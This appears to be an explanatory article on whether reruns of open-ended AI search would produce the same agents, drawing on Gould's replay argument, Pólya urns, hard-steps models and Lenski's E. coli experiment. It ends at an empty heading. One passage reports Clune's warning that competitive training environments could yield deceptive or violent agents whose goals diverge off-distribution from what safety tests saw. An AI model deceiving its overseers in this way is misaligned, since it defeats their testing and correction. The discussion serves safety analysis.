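# Historical contingency in open-ended search: would a rerun produce the same agents?

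## What is open-ended search, and what can differ when it is run again?

Open-ended search is a process that keeps producing new tasks, agents or designs without a fixed final objective. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organism for about four billion years without a target organism. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software, hardware and chemistry, have spent decades trying to make computer programs generate novelty in the same way. Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the idea as a way to build capable AI agents. An outcome is historically contingent if it depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life on Earth would turn out the same if its history were rerun. Nobody can restart life on Earth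 to find out, but researchers can rerun a computer search from the beginning.

Open-ended search is usually contrasted with directed search. In directed search, the designers specify one objective, such as the share of photographs that a neural network labels correctly, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that score. In open-ended search, the designers set up conditions and incentives but leave the end product unspecified. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) makes roughly this distinction, whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent, the small repeated weight adjustments behind most modern AI.

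Researchers define open-endedness in several ways. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, collected several definitions from artificial life, some about endless new adaptations and others about complexity that can grow without limit. They found no agreed way to measure any of them. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still finds no rigorous definition in the literature and proposes one in which performance must keep improving in a way that keeps requiring new information.

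*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer, a definition that later work on safety has adopted. The observer sees the products one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and T, some later product T′ is harder to predict on average, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more history always reduces the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t′ lies between t and T. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because nothing new arrives once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that jumps between unrelated channels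 is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Those formulas average over the system's own randomness, as if the observer had watched many identical copies of it. The definition therefore doesn't require two copies to produce the same things. A system can satisfy it whether its runs all follow one path or diverge.

### The loop

Most open-ended systems repeat a short cycle. The program picks an item from an archive of earlier products, makes an altered copy, and adds the copy to the archive if it is new or useful enough.

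The designers decide what counts as "new". In novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, they choose a way to describe behaviour as a point in space, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that a candidate's novelty is its average distance from the nearest behaviours already seen, and that this score replaces the usual measure of success. A robot that ends up somewhere unusual therefore gets offspring even if it is far from the exit.

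Recent systems use a language model to make the altered copies. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts from a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system selects parents from the archive, has them modify their own code, and tests the results. An offspring enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, because otherwise it could not produce offspring of its own. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. A follow-up system, *Hyperagents* (2026), also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. Its experiments include a version with no archive, to isolate the archive's contribution.

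The archive matters because it stores stepping stones, intermediate products that make later ones reachable, often without resembling them. For example, the microwave oven came from radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced it. A run can only build on the stepping stones it happens to have found.

Open-ended search can overlap with directed search. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) points out that novelty search, when used to find a path, is essentially a variant of a classic goal-directed planning algorithm, and argues that human innovators usually have a goal, though a very high-level one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, yet it was trained for a definite aim, which was to win. For the question of reruns, the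 label matters less than how much the incentive leaves undecided. An incentive to win at Go leaves a good deal undecided, though less than an incentive to behave in some way nobody has seen yet, which leaves nearly everything open.

### AI-generating algorithms

The most ambitious use of such a process is to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) called a system that does this an AI-generating algorithm. Researchers would build a process that automatically learns the networks' architecture, their learning algorithms, and the environments in which they learn, instead of inventing the components of intelligence by hand and then fitting them together. Clune's main argument that this can work is that it worked once before, when Darwinian evolution produced the human mind.

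Environments were the least developed of the three, and Clune's example of a first step is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It begins with one easy obstacle course and one simulated walking robot. When the robot walks the course well enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap or making a stump taller. It tries current robots on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any. Otherwise, it copies the best performer and trains the copy on the new course, while training on the old courses continues. The program can also transfer robots between courses later, and in many cases a transferred robot did much better than the one already on the course, whose training had stalled.

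Clune presumed, without experimental evidence, that "different runs of the same AI-GA" would lead to different kinds of intelligence, even to alien cultures. He found this appealing because it would let researchers study the range of possible minds. Clune also warned that the values of an AI produced this way are less likely to match human ones, and that an environment built on ruthless competition could produce deception or violence because those behaviors bring an advantage. Reruns matter to safety testers because any agent they test comes from a single run. If another run of the same process can produce an agent with different dispositions, reassuring test results for the first agent may not apply to the second.

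### Where chance enters

The recipe is everything the designers fix beforehand: the code, the data or environment generator, the settings and the compute. A run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and a rerun is another execution of the same recipe. The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Computers mostly produce "random" numbers by a deterministic calculation, so the same seed gives the same sequence. A rerun with every seed unchanged should repeat the run exactly, so the informative reruns use new seeds.

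| Source of chance | What it decides | Can a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The numbers a network starts from | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples the network sees early, and which it sees together | Yes |
| Generated tasks | How the generator alters a course or problem, and so what later ones descend from | Yes, if the generator uses seeded numbers |
| Action sampling | Which of several possible moves an agent tries, and so what it experiences | Yes, in a seeded simulator |
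| Language-model sampling | Which words or code the model writes when it proposes a change | Only if the team controls the model's random numbers |
| Hardware | The order in which a chip adds numbers | No |

Hardware can make a rerun differ because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI training, splits each operation among thousands of threads, and the order in which they finish can vary. Designers can force a fixed order on one type of GPU, though this slows the computation, but according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*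 (2024), those controls do not remove differences between GPU types.

Even so small a disturbance can make training runs differ about as much as a fresh set of initial weights does. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of chance, varying only that source. Initial weights, data order, random alterations to the images and low-level GPU operations all produced about the same spread. They then changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and got nearly as much variation as from all the other sources together. Training amplifies small differences in the weights, so any source of chance that changes them at all has about the same effect.

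*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also found that hardware can make runs differ. With everything else held constant on a GPU, the weights of two runs diverged within 100 steps. It found more benefit from controlling seeds, since fixing initial weights and data order together reduced the disagreement between runs. Both works studied ordinary directed training, where the tasks stay the same whatever the network does. In an open-ended system, a small early difference can also lead to a different set of later tasks.

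### Noise, lock-in and starting conditions

Differences between runs can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Some random variation averages out if a process runs long enough. If you repeatedly draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red and one blue ball, putting it back each time, the share of red draws approaches one half in every run. The standard deviation of that share, its typical distance from the average, is 0.05 after 100 draws and 0.005 after 10,000.

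Early chance events can have a lasting effect on a run. In a Pólya urn, for example, each drawn ball is put back with another of the same colour, so the early draws change the odds of all the later ones. In every run, the share of red balls eventually almost stops changing, but it settles at a different value each time. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29 across runs.

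Each sequence of n draws with r reds has the same probability, r!(n−r)!/(n+1)!, because reordering the draws only reorders the factors in the numerator. There are n!/(r!(n−r)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives the probability of r reds, 1/(n+1), so after 100 draws every count of reds from 0 to 100 has the same chance, 1 in 101. In the limit, the share of reds is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

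Suppose one run has given 70 reds in its first 100 draws, so the urn now holds 71 red and 31 blue balls. If we copy this urn many times and let each copy continue separately, the final shares of red follow a Beta distribution with parameters 71 and 31, which has a mean of about 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The first draw moved the expected final share from 0.50 to either 0.67 or 0.33, whereas the hundred-and-first moves it by less than 0.01. Someone who had watched this urn could predict its final share fairly well but would have learned nothing about where a fresh urn will settle.

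Runs can also differ because their starting conditions differ, even if nothing after the start is random. Summers and Dinneen's altered weight is a pure case, since everything after it was deterministic. Urns show a milder form. If an urn starts with two red balls and one blue, the average final share of red across runs rises to 0.67. If it starts with 100 of each colour, the final shares cluster around one half with a standard deviation of 0.035, because each early draw barely changes the proportions. The starting mix therefore affects both the average result and how much runs vary around it.

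Neither colour has an advantage in the plain Pólya urn, so it models unselected properties, those that neither selection nor the training signal directly rewards. Selection can be added by returning a drawn red ball with two more reds and a drawn blue ball with only one more blue. Nearly the whole urn then turns red in every run, whatever the early draws. Suppose this urn starts with one blue ball and two reds, one of them spotted, and each added red matches the drawn ball, spotted or not. Every run still ends almost entirely red, but the share of reds with spots settles at a different value each time.

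In real systems, the same pattern to look for is that selected properties tend to repeat across runs, while properties not under selection tend to vary. The urn example cannot show that real systems follow this pattern. In their position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) expect small changes in initial conditions or intermediate products to cascade until an open-ended system leaves its earlier path, but they did not measure this.

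### What counts as the same outcome

Whether two runs ended in the same place also depends on how closely one looks. Every Pólya urn settles regardless of its history, so two runs always match if one checks only whether they settled. They can still differ in which colour won, because that depends entirely on the history of each run.

Trained agents from different runs can be compared on at least five levels: score, skill, strategy, internal mechanism and goal. Suppose two runs of POET each end with a robot that finishes a certain course in the same time, so their scores match. The robots may still differ in skill if only one can also clear wide gaps. If they have the same skills, they may differ in strategy, with one hopping over stumps and the other climbing over them. Robots with the same strategy may rely on different internal mechanisms, meaning different computations inside their networks.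 And agents sophisticated enough to be said to have goals can behave the same way in training while pursuing different ones.

Runs that reach nearly the same score can still differ considerably in behaviour. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had an average accuracy near 90%, with a standard deviation across runs of only about a quarter of a percentage point, but pairs of these networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images on average.

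Training usually rewards the score and shapes the other levels only through their effect on it. If there is only one good way to cross a gap, the strategy will probably repeat too, even though it isn't rewarded directly. Goals are the hardest to check, because two agents with different goals can act alike on everything in training and behave differently only off-distribution, in situations unlike those they trained on.

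## Would life have turned out the same if its history were replayed?

Stephen Jay Gould asked this question in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in the Canadian Rockies that preserves animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. He imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to an earlier point, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. He concluded that life would turn out very differently and would probably include nothing like humans. His best-known opponent is Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who, according to Natural History magazine, made his name with doctoral research on the same fossils.

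### Gould's argument

Gould began with the variety of Cambrian animals. Most of today's phyla (major divisions of animals, such as the molluscs) were already present, along with creatures that seemed to fit no living group. One of these, *Opabinia*, had five eyes and a flexible trunk. Gould inferred that early animals had many more basic body plans than survive now.

Most of those body plans disappeared, and Gould attributed the difference between survivors and losers to luck. He rejected the view that the early variety was real but the losers were bound to lose. In a passage quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, he described it as the belief that the losers were "chaff". He argued that no biologist looking at the Cambrian animals could have picked the winners, because they did not stand out in anatomical complexity, specialisation or ecological prominence.

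Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that Gould goes here from saying an observer couldn't have predicted the survivors to concluding that they survived by chance. That inference is open to question, because the survivors may have had some advantage that fossils don't preserve, such as a tolerance for foul water. In that case nobody could have predicted which ones would survive, yet the same ones might survive every time.

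The last premise is that early losses were permanent, because body plans changed little once they existed and later evolution could only work with the ones that were left. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal that he placed near the origin of the vertebrates. According to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, he reasoned that if conditions had been slightly different, *Pikaia* would have died out and unfamiliar animals would have taken the place of the vertebrates. Gould also pointed to later accidents: the lobe-finned fishes, from which all four-limbed animals descend, seemed unlikely survivors, and mammals diversified only after the large dinosaurs had gone.

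Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three events had an independent one-in-ten chance of going the way it did. All three would then go that way in one replay out of a thousand. Gould thought the human mind "would probably never arise again" in a thousand replays. But this calculation gives only the chance of reaching intelligence by the route that life actually took. The chance of intelligence arising at all would be higher if other routes also lead to it, as Conway Morris thinks they do.

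Later work on the fossils weakened the claim about variety. Palaeontologists began to classify the strange animals by the features they shared with living groups rather than by their unusual ones. Many turned out to be early side branches of the lineages that led to modern phyla. *Hallucigenia*, a spiny creature that once seemed unlike any other animal, is now classified as an early relative of the velvet worms.

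Powell and Mariscal argue that this leaves the dispute unresolved. A family tree shows how animals are related, but it doesn't show how much they differed in form or why some died out. A smaller range of Cambrian forms doesn't help Gould's opponents either, because they need good designs to have outcompeted bad ones, and designs that never arose can't compete. This seems right, though the reclassification still weakens Gould's case somewhat. If there were fewer body plans to lose, a lottery among them could change less, so his case has to rest more on the later accidents.

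### Conway Morris's reply

In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris answered with convergent evolution, the independent origin of similar features in separate lineages. Among the many cases he collected were dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, which both evolved flippers from the limbs of land animals. If lineages with different histories repeatedly evolve the same designs, he argued, there can't be many workable designs, and natural selection will produce them whatever course history takes. In his words, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." Conway Morris (2010) repeated the claim in *Evolution*, calling evolution "remarkably predictable". On this view, the loss of *Pikaia* need not have mattered much, since some other lineage could have produced intelligent animals.

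A list of convergences doesn't establish this by itself. According to Powell and Mariscal, the argument also requires that the same design problems come up throughout the history of life, that they have few solutions, and that selection can reach those solutions from very different ancestors.

Camera eyes meet these requirements fairly well. A camera eye uses a lens to focus an image on a light-sensitive layer, as the human eye does. Squid have such eyes, and Powell and Mariscal also list examples among arthropods, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish) and even single-celled organisms. Light is available over much of the planet, and the laws of optics allow few ways of forming a sharp image. Clear lenses recur because selection favours them, but different lineages have built them from different proteins because selection has less effect on which clear protein is used.

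The eyes did not evolve wholly independently, however. Animals as distantly related as vertebrates and arthropods share a gene, Pax-6, that triggers eye development, and the light-sensing cell itself may have evolved only once. Powell and Mariscal reply that Pax-6 doesn't determine the layout of lens and retina, and that the common ancestor of these animals probably had no complex eye. They conclude that complex eyes would reliably evolve in any replay that started with light-sensing cells. It is unknown whether a replay from an earlier point would produce those cells.

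Most lineages with simple eyespots never evolved a lens, but an outcome that is unlikely in any single lineage can still be close to certain in the history as a whole. Suppose 100 lineages each have an independent 5% chance of evolving a camera eye. The chance that none does is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so at least one lineage evolves the eye in about 99.4% of replays.

### When the convergent lineages are relatives

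That calculation assumes that the lineages are independent, which is questionable for the most famous natural replay of evolution, the anoles of the Caribbean. Anoles are small insect-eating lizards. On the largest islands, most species belong to one of a few types, each suited to a particular habitat. Ground-running anoles have long legs and smaller toe pads, while twig-dwelling anoles have short legs and short tails. Lizards of the same type look strikingly alike from island to island.

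The same set of lizard types evolved separately on each island, rather than each type evolving once and then spreading. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) describes how the biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed this in 1998 by working out how the species were related. A twig lizard on one island is almost never closely related to the twig lizards on another, and its nearest relatives are usually lizards of other types on its own island. Losos's team took this repeated evolution as evidence against Gould.

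Powell and Mariscal regard the anoles as an invalid test of Gould's thesis. The lizards evolved on separate islands, but they all started with much the same anatomy and the same way of developing from an egg. That shared inheritance, as much as the demands of life on a twig, may explain why they changed in the same ways. The islands are like copies of one Pólya urn made after 100 draws, and we can infer very little about a fresh urn from the copies' agreement.

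They call such cases "Gouldian repetition" because Gould expected them. He described how crustaceans have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs by reusing the same inherited developmental pathways. If an ancestor with the machinery a trait needs appears in only one history in a thousand, the trait can appear in at most one in a thousand, however many of the ancestor's descendants evolve it.

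The number of times a trait has evolved is a poor guide to whether it would evolve again in a replay. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but they could do so only in a history that contained ants. The drum-like ear is stronger evidence, because insects have evolved one over 20 times and vertebrates evolved a similar structure using very different developmental machinery. Powell and Mariscal propose judging each convergence on its specificity (how detailed the resemblance is), its independence (how little of the relevant machinery the lineages inherited in common) and its scope (how widely the conditions for it would hold). Camera eyes score well on all three, while anole lizards resemble each other closely but share much of the relevant inherited machinery.

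Losos argues in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint* that similar features in similar environments are often the result of natural selection. Selection and common ancestry can both contribute. Selection may explain the short legs of twig lizards, and common ancestry may explain why the lizards on every island could evolve them so readily.

The wider record fits this mixture. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of experiments and field evidence, found that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, and that convergent changes more often involve the same gene when the species are closely related. Distant lineages often evolve different solutions to the same problem. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses chiselling teeth and a long, flexible finger.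 New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its birds and insects evolved into kiwis, moas and giant flightless insects rather than close copies of the mammals found elsewhere.

Blount and colleagues also note that nobody knows how many lineages had the opportunity to converge and didn't. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but that figure means little without the number of predators that faced the same conditions and never grew them. One can compile a long list of convergences and an equally long list of one-offs, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus, but neither list shows how often lineages converge when they have the opportunity.

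### Two meanings of contingency

Some of the disagreement comes from Gould's own wording. The philosopher John Beatty noticed that *Wonderful Life* describes two experiments, one that restarts the tape from the same conditions and another that makes a tiny change at the outset. Blount and colleagues connect these to two meanings of contingency, which are unpredictability, where the same start can lead to different ends, and causal dependence, where the end depends on the particular path that led to it.

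Chance and dependence on the past can each occur without the other. Coin tosses are unpredictable, but no toss depends on the ones before it. In the network where Summers and Dinneen altered a single weight, training involved no chance, yet the result depended on the exact starting point. Evolution usually involves both, because random mutations send populations down different paths and the path taken affects what can evolve next. Beatty's definition of contingency also covers both. He wrote that an outcome is contingent if it depends on "a particular past that was not bound to happen".

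The anoles are mainly evidence about unpredictability. Similar lizards colonised similar islands and evolved into much the same types, so in this case similar starts led to similar ends. They reveal little about causal dependence, because the colonists' earlier histories were nearly identical. Camera eyes do provide evidence about causal dependence, because the lineages of squid and vertebrates split more than 500 million years ago and still evolved similar eyes. Those eyes therefore can't depend on the details of either lineage's history.

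Gould's case depends on both meanings of contingency. His lottery claim, that the same Cambrian animals could have left different survivors, is about unpredictability, while his point about *Pikaia* is about causal dependence. Conway Morris could accept the whole lottery claim and still maintain that different survivors would have given rise to similar creatures. His main evidence, convergence, hardly bears on the lottery. Testing the lottery directly would require running the same extinction more than once, which biologists can approximate only on a small scale, as in the long-term laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*.

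### Observers and hard steps

Human-like intelligence raises a further difficulty. Anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve must live in a history where it did. Suppose that intelligence arises in half of all histories, or alternatively in one out of a billion. In both cases, everyone able to ask the question will look back and find intelligence in their own past. Our existence therefore seems to give no reason to prefer one figure to the other. (Some philosophers dispute this, and hold that one's own existence favours whichever hypothesis implies more observers.)

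The objection has limits. Humans could have evolved even if squid had never acquired camera eyes, so the squid's eye is evidence about what evolution tends to produce. So is tool use in octopuses, whose last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny worm. But humans could only have appeared in a history with complex animals. The squid and the octopus therefore show what tends to evolve once complex animals exist, though histories with complex animals could still be rare.

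In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the same kind of reasoning to argue that intelligence is very improbable. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. It would be an odd coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star, since the two have no obvious connection. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would then almost never evolve, but where it did, it would have to appear before the star died, and probably well into the star's life.

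He suggested that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would on average take much longer than the planet has. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the rare histories that finish within the total available time *T*, the share that have finished by *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, and the average finishing time is *n*/(*n* + 1) of *T*. This is half the available time for one step, two thirds for two and four fifths for four.

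Carter settled on one or two hard steps because humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's life. Later models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable in another 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun dies. On these estimates, humans arrived 70% to 80% of the way through the time available, which is near the average for two to four steps. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimates that roughly three to nine steps would fit Earth's history reasonably well. A single arrival date isn't enough to determine the number, because even with one hard step, three in ten of the successful histories would finish in the last 30% of the time available.

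Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenged the whole approach in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025). They examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, animals themselves, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for calling them improbable.

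Something can also look unique because evidence of earlier or rival origins has vanished. For instance, biologists long believed that only one lineage had ever turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organelle, over a billion years ago, and that all algae and plants inherited it. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

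An innovation may also prevent its own repetition. The first microbes to release oxygen may have outcompeted any newcomers before they could perfect the chemistry. The oxygen then destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily start again. Such an innovation would appear in nearly every history, but only once in each. The number of times a trait evolved in our history can therefore mislead us about how many replays would produce it. Ant mimicry evolved dozens of times but might be absent from most replays, while complex cells, which evolved once, might appear in most of them.

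Mills and colleagues have better evidence for some of their candidates than for others. At least four other lineages, including land plants, evolved bodies comparably complex to those of animals, although their cells can't swallow other cells as animal cells can. For the origin of life and of complex cells, the alternative explanations are still largely conjecture.

They also offer an explanation for the late arrival of humans, which Carter had found hard to imagine. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach this until about 400 million years ago, so it has been fit for humans for only about 9% of the Earth's history. This explains the delay without any improbable biological step, but only if oxygen was likely to rise. Mills and colleagues argue that it probably was, once photosynthesis existed,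 and accept that otherwise the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. In an article for The Space Review, they suggest that astronomers look for signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis on planets around other stars, each of which would amount to a separate run.

### Description and fact

Much of the dispute between Gould and his critics concerns the level of description. Gould himself called the question "one of scale, or level of focus". He granted that the laws of nature "set the channels in which organic design must evolve", but said the channels were too broad to determine the details that interest most biologists. George McGhee, another collector of convergences, predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Gould could have agreed if McGhee meant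 only that they would be streamlined. But McGhee's evidence for any further resemblance comes only from vertebrates, and squid, which are also streamlined, otherwise look like neither animal.

The word "convergence" is defined just as loosely. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings are built very differently, so this can be counted as one outcome or three. Stayton (2015), in *What does convergent evolution mean?*, found that biologists define and measure convergence inconsistently, which undermines what they infer from it about the limits of evolution. Gould remarked that general outcomes such as streamlining are less interesting than anatomical details, but this is a matter of taste that fossil evidence cannot refute.

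Once it is clear which outcome is being described, the two sides agree on more than their books suggest. Gould could accept that a replay with complex sea animals would produce streamlined swimmers, and Mills and colleagues, who think human-like intelligence fairly probable, don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Their factual disagreement is about outcomes between these two, above all whether some other lineage would have produced a species capable of building a civilisation. Several ingredients of intelligence, such as tool use and problem-solving, appear in animals as distantly related as crows and octopuses. As far as anyone knows, the full combination has appeared only in humans and perhaps their closest extinct relatives. This could be because it was a fluke, or because the first species to acquire it drove out its rivals, as some researchers think humans did to the Neanderthals,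 and a single history isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

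## What happened when biologists ran evolution many times over?

The longest-running experiment of this kind began on 24 February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. They have evolved in separate flasks ever since, under conditions his laboratory kept as close to identical as it could, so the experiment in effect runs evolution twelve times from the same starting point. Lenski was not breeding towards any particular kind of bacterium. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, he describes the questions behind the experiment as open-ended ones about how evolution proceeds over time and how repeatable it is.

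Lenski's *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)* describes the daily routine. A researcher moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask of broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold within hours, use up the glucose and then stop growing until the next transfer. Growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so each day adds about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80°C. The frozen cells stay alive, so the team can thaw an ancestor and grow it beside its descendants, or restart a population from any saved point.

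The Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) has moved between laboratories and stopped for several months during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *LTEE Updates*, it restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations. At its usual pace, it would have reached about 84,600 generations by early October 2026 if nothing has interrupted the transfers.

Mutations arise at random, and chance also affects whether a new one reaches the next flask. Suppose a mutation appears three doublings before the glucose runs out, so that eight cells carry it by the time of the transfer. Each cell has a 1% chance of being transferred, so the chance that at least one is transferred is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Even a very useful mutation therefore usually disappears on its first day. The populations are so large that every possible change to a single letter of the DNA has probably occurred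 many times in each of them, but the surviving changes became established in a different order in each flask.

### What repeated and what did not

Lenski's team measures fitness by growing an evolved strain and the ancestor together in one flask and dividing the evolved strain's number of doublings by the ancestor's. All twelve populations improved quickly at first and more slowly later. After 20,000 generations, they were growing about 70% faster than the ancestor. Zachary Blount, a longtime researcher on the experiment, reported in American Scientist that by 60,000 generations the populations had reached very similar but not identical levels of fitness. All twelve also have larger cells than the ancestor, and many have lost the ability to live on foods that the flasks don't contain.

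The same genes tended to mutate too. In *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues (2016) sequenced 264 genomes from the frozen samples. In the populations that kept a normal mutation rate, half of the single-letter changes that alter a protein were in 57 genes, which make up about 2% of the protein-coding DNA. Some of that concentration comes from counting only genes that had mutated at least twice, but it is still far more than chance would produce.

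The exact mutations mostly differ between populations. When two populations have mutations in the same gene, the mutations are usually at different positions. Blount and colleagues found that in many such experiments, replicate populations resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in the traits that produce it, and least in the underlying mutations.

Mutation rates also diverged. Six of the twelve populations evolved faults in DNA repair that made them mutate much faster than the others. A high mutation rate does not directly help a cell grow. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, it raises the chance of further useful mutations, and the fault can spread along with one of those. Selection for a high mutation rate is therefore indirect, and the other six populations went more than 80,000 generations without evolving one.

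Some populations split into lineages that live side by side. In one population, two types arose within the first 6,000 generations and have coexisted ever since. One grows faster while there is glucose, and the other does better after it runs out. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, sequenced whole populations and found lasting coexistence in at least nine of the twelve. Before then, it had seemed peculiar to one population. The tendency to split may therefore be fairly repeatable even if the timing and the types are not. When Blount wrote about these communities in 2017, nobody had studied most of them closely enough to know whether they had all split in the same way.

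One recent change shows how a trait that doesn't affect fitness can take over a population. Lenski started six populations from a strain that can't use the sugar arabinose and six from a strain that can, because of a one-letter difference in its DNA. The flasks contain no arabinose, so the difference doesn't affect fitness, but it makes colonies grow red or white on a test plate, which helps researchers spot contamination. At 80,000 generations, a plate from one of the white populations had a single red colony among about a hundred. At 80,500 generations, about half the colonies were red, and by 80,767 all 54 were. Sequencing ruled out contamination. Alexa Morton, who then ran the daily transfers, reported on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website that the original one-letter change had exactly reversed, which nobody had seen in over 30 years. She inferred that the reversal had spread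 because it shared a genome with a useful mutation.

### The population that grew on citrate

The broth contains another possible food, citrate, at about eleven times the concentration of glucose. Lenski's recipe includes it because it helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* has the chemistry to digest citrate and a gene for a protein that brings it into the cell, but it switches that gene on only when there is no oxygen. The flasks have plenty of oxygen. For more than 30,000 generations, no population used the citrate.

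In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. Its population, labelled Ara-3, had passed 33,000 generations. Some of its cells were growing on citrate, and the extra food had made the population several times larger. The frozen samples contained such cells from generation 31,500 onwards. These cells carried mutations found only in Ara-3, so they couldn't have come from outside.

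Two explanations could account for so long a wait. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time. Or it might need a fairly ordinary mutation that works only in cells that already carry certain others. Researchers can test these explanations with a replay experiment, in which they restart a run many times from saved points in its history. Early and late samples should produce the trait equally often if the mutation was simply rare, but later samples should produce it more often if it depended on earlier mutations.

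Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) reported the replays in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. They ran three experiments with cells that could not use citrate, taken from the ancestor and from many later points in the history of Ara-3. In one, they kept 72 cultures going under the usual daily transfers, and citrate use evolved in four. In the others, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for colonies. Citrate use evolved in five of 340 cultures in the smaller experiment and in eight of 2,800 in the larger.

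All 17 successes came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. The team found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that at least one mutation making citrate use more likely had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the trait itself. The earlier mutations raised the odds of evolving citrate use only from undetectable to very low.

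Later genetic work found that the trait switched on when a stretch of DNA was copied and the copy of the citrate gene landed beside a control region that is active when oxygen is present. The first cells with this change grew only weakly on citrate, and further mutations improved their growth. As of August 2024, when Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* marked that milestone, Ara-3 was still the only one of the twelve populations that could grow on citrate with oxygen present.

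### Does the trait need a special history?

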